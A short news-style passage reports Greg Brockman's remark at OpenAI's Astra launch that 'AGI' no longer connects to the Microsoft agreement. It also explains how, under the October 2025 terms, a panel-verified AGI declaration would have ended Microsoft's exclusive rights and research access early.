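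When a reporter asked at Astra's launch whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the word no longer had any connection with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a concept for the company's mission. Under the agreement's October 2025 terms, if a panel had verified AGI in the month of the launch, Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights, and its access to OpenAI's research methods would have ended more than four years early.
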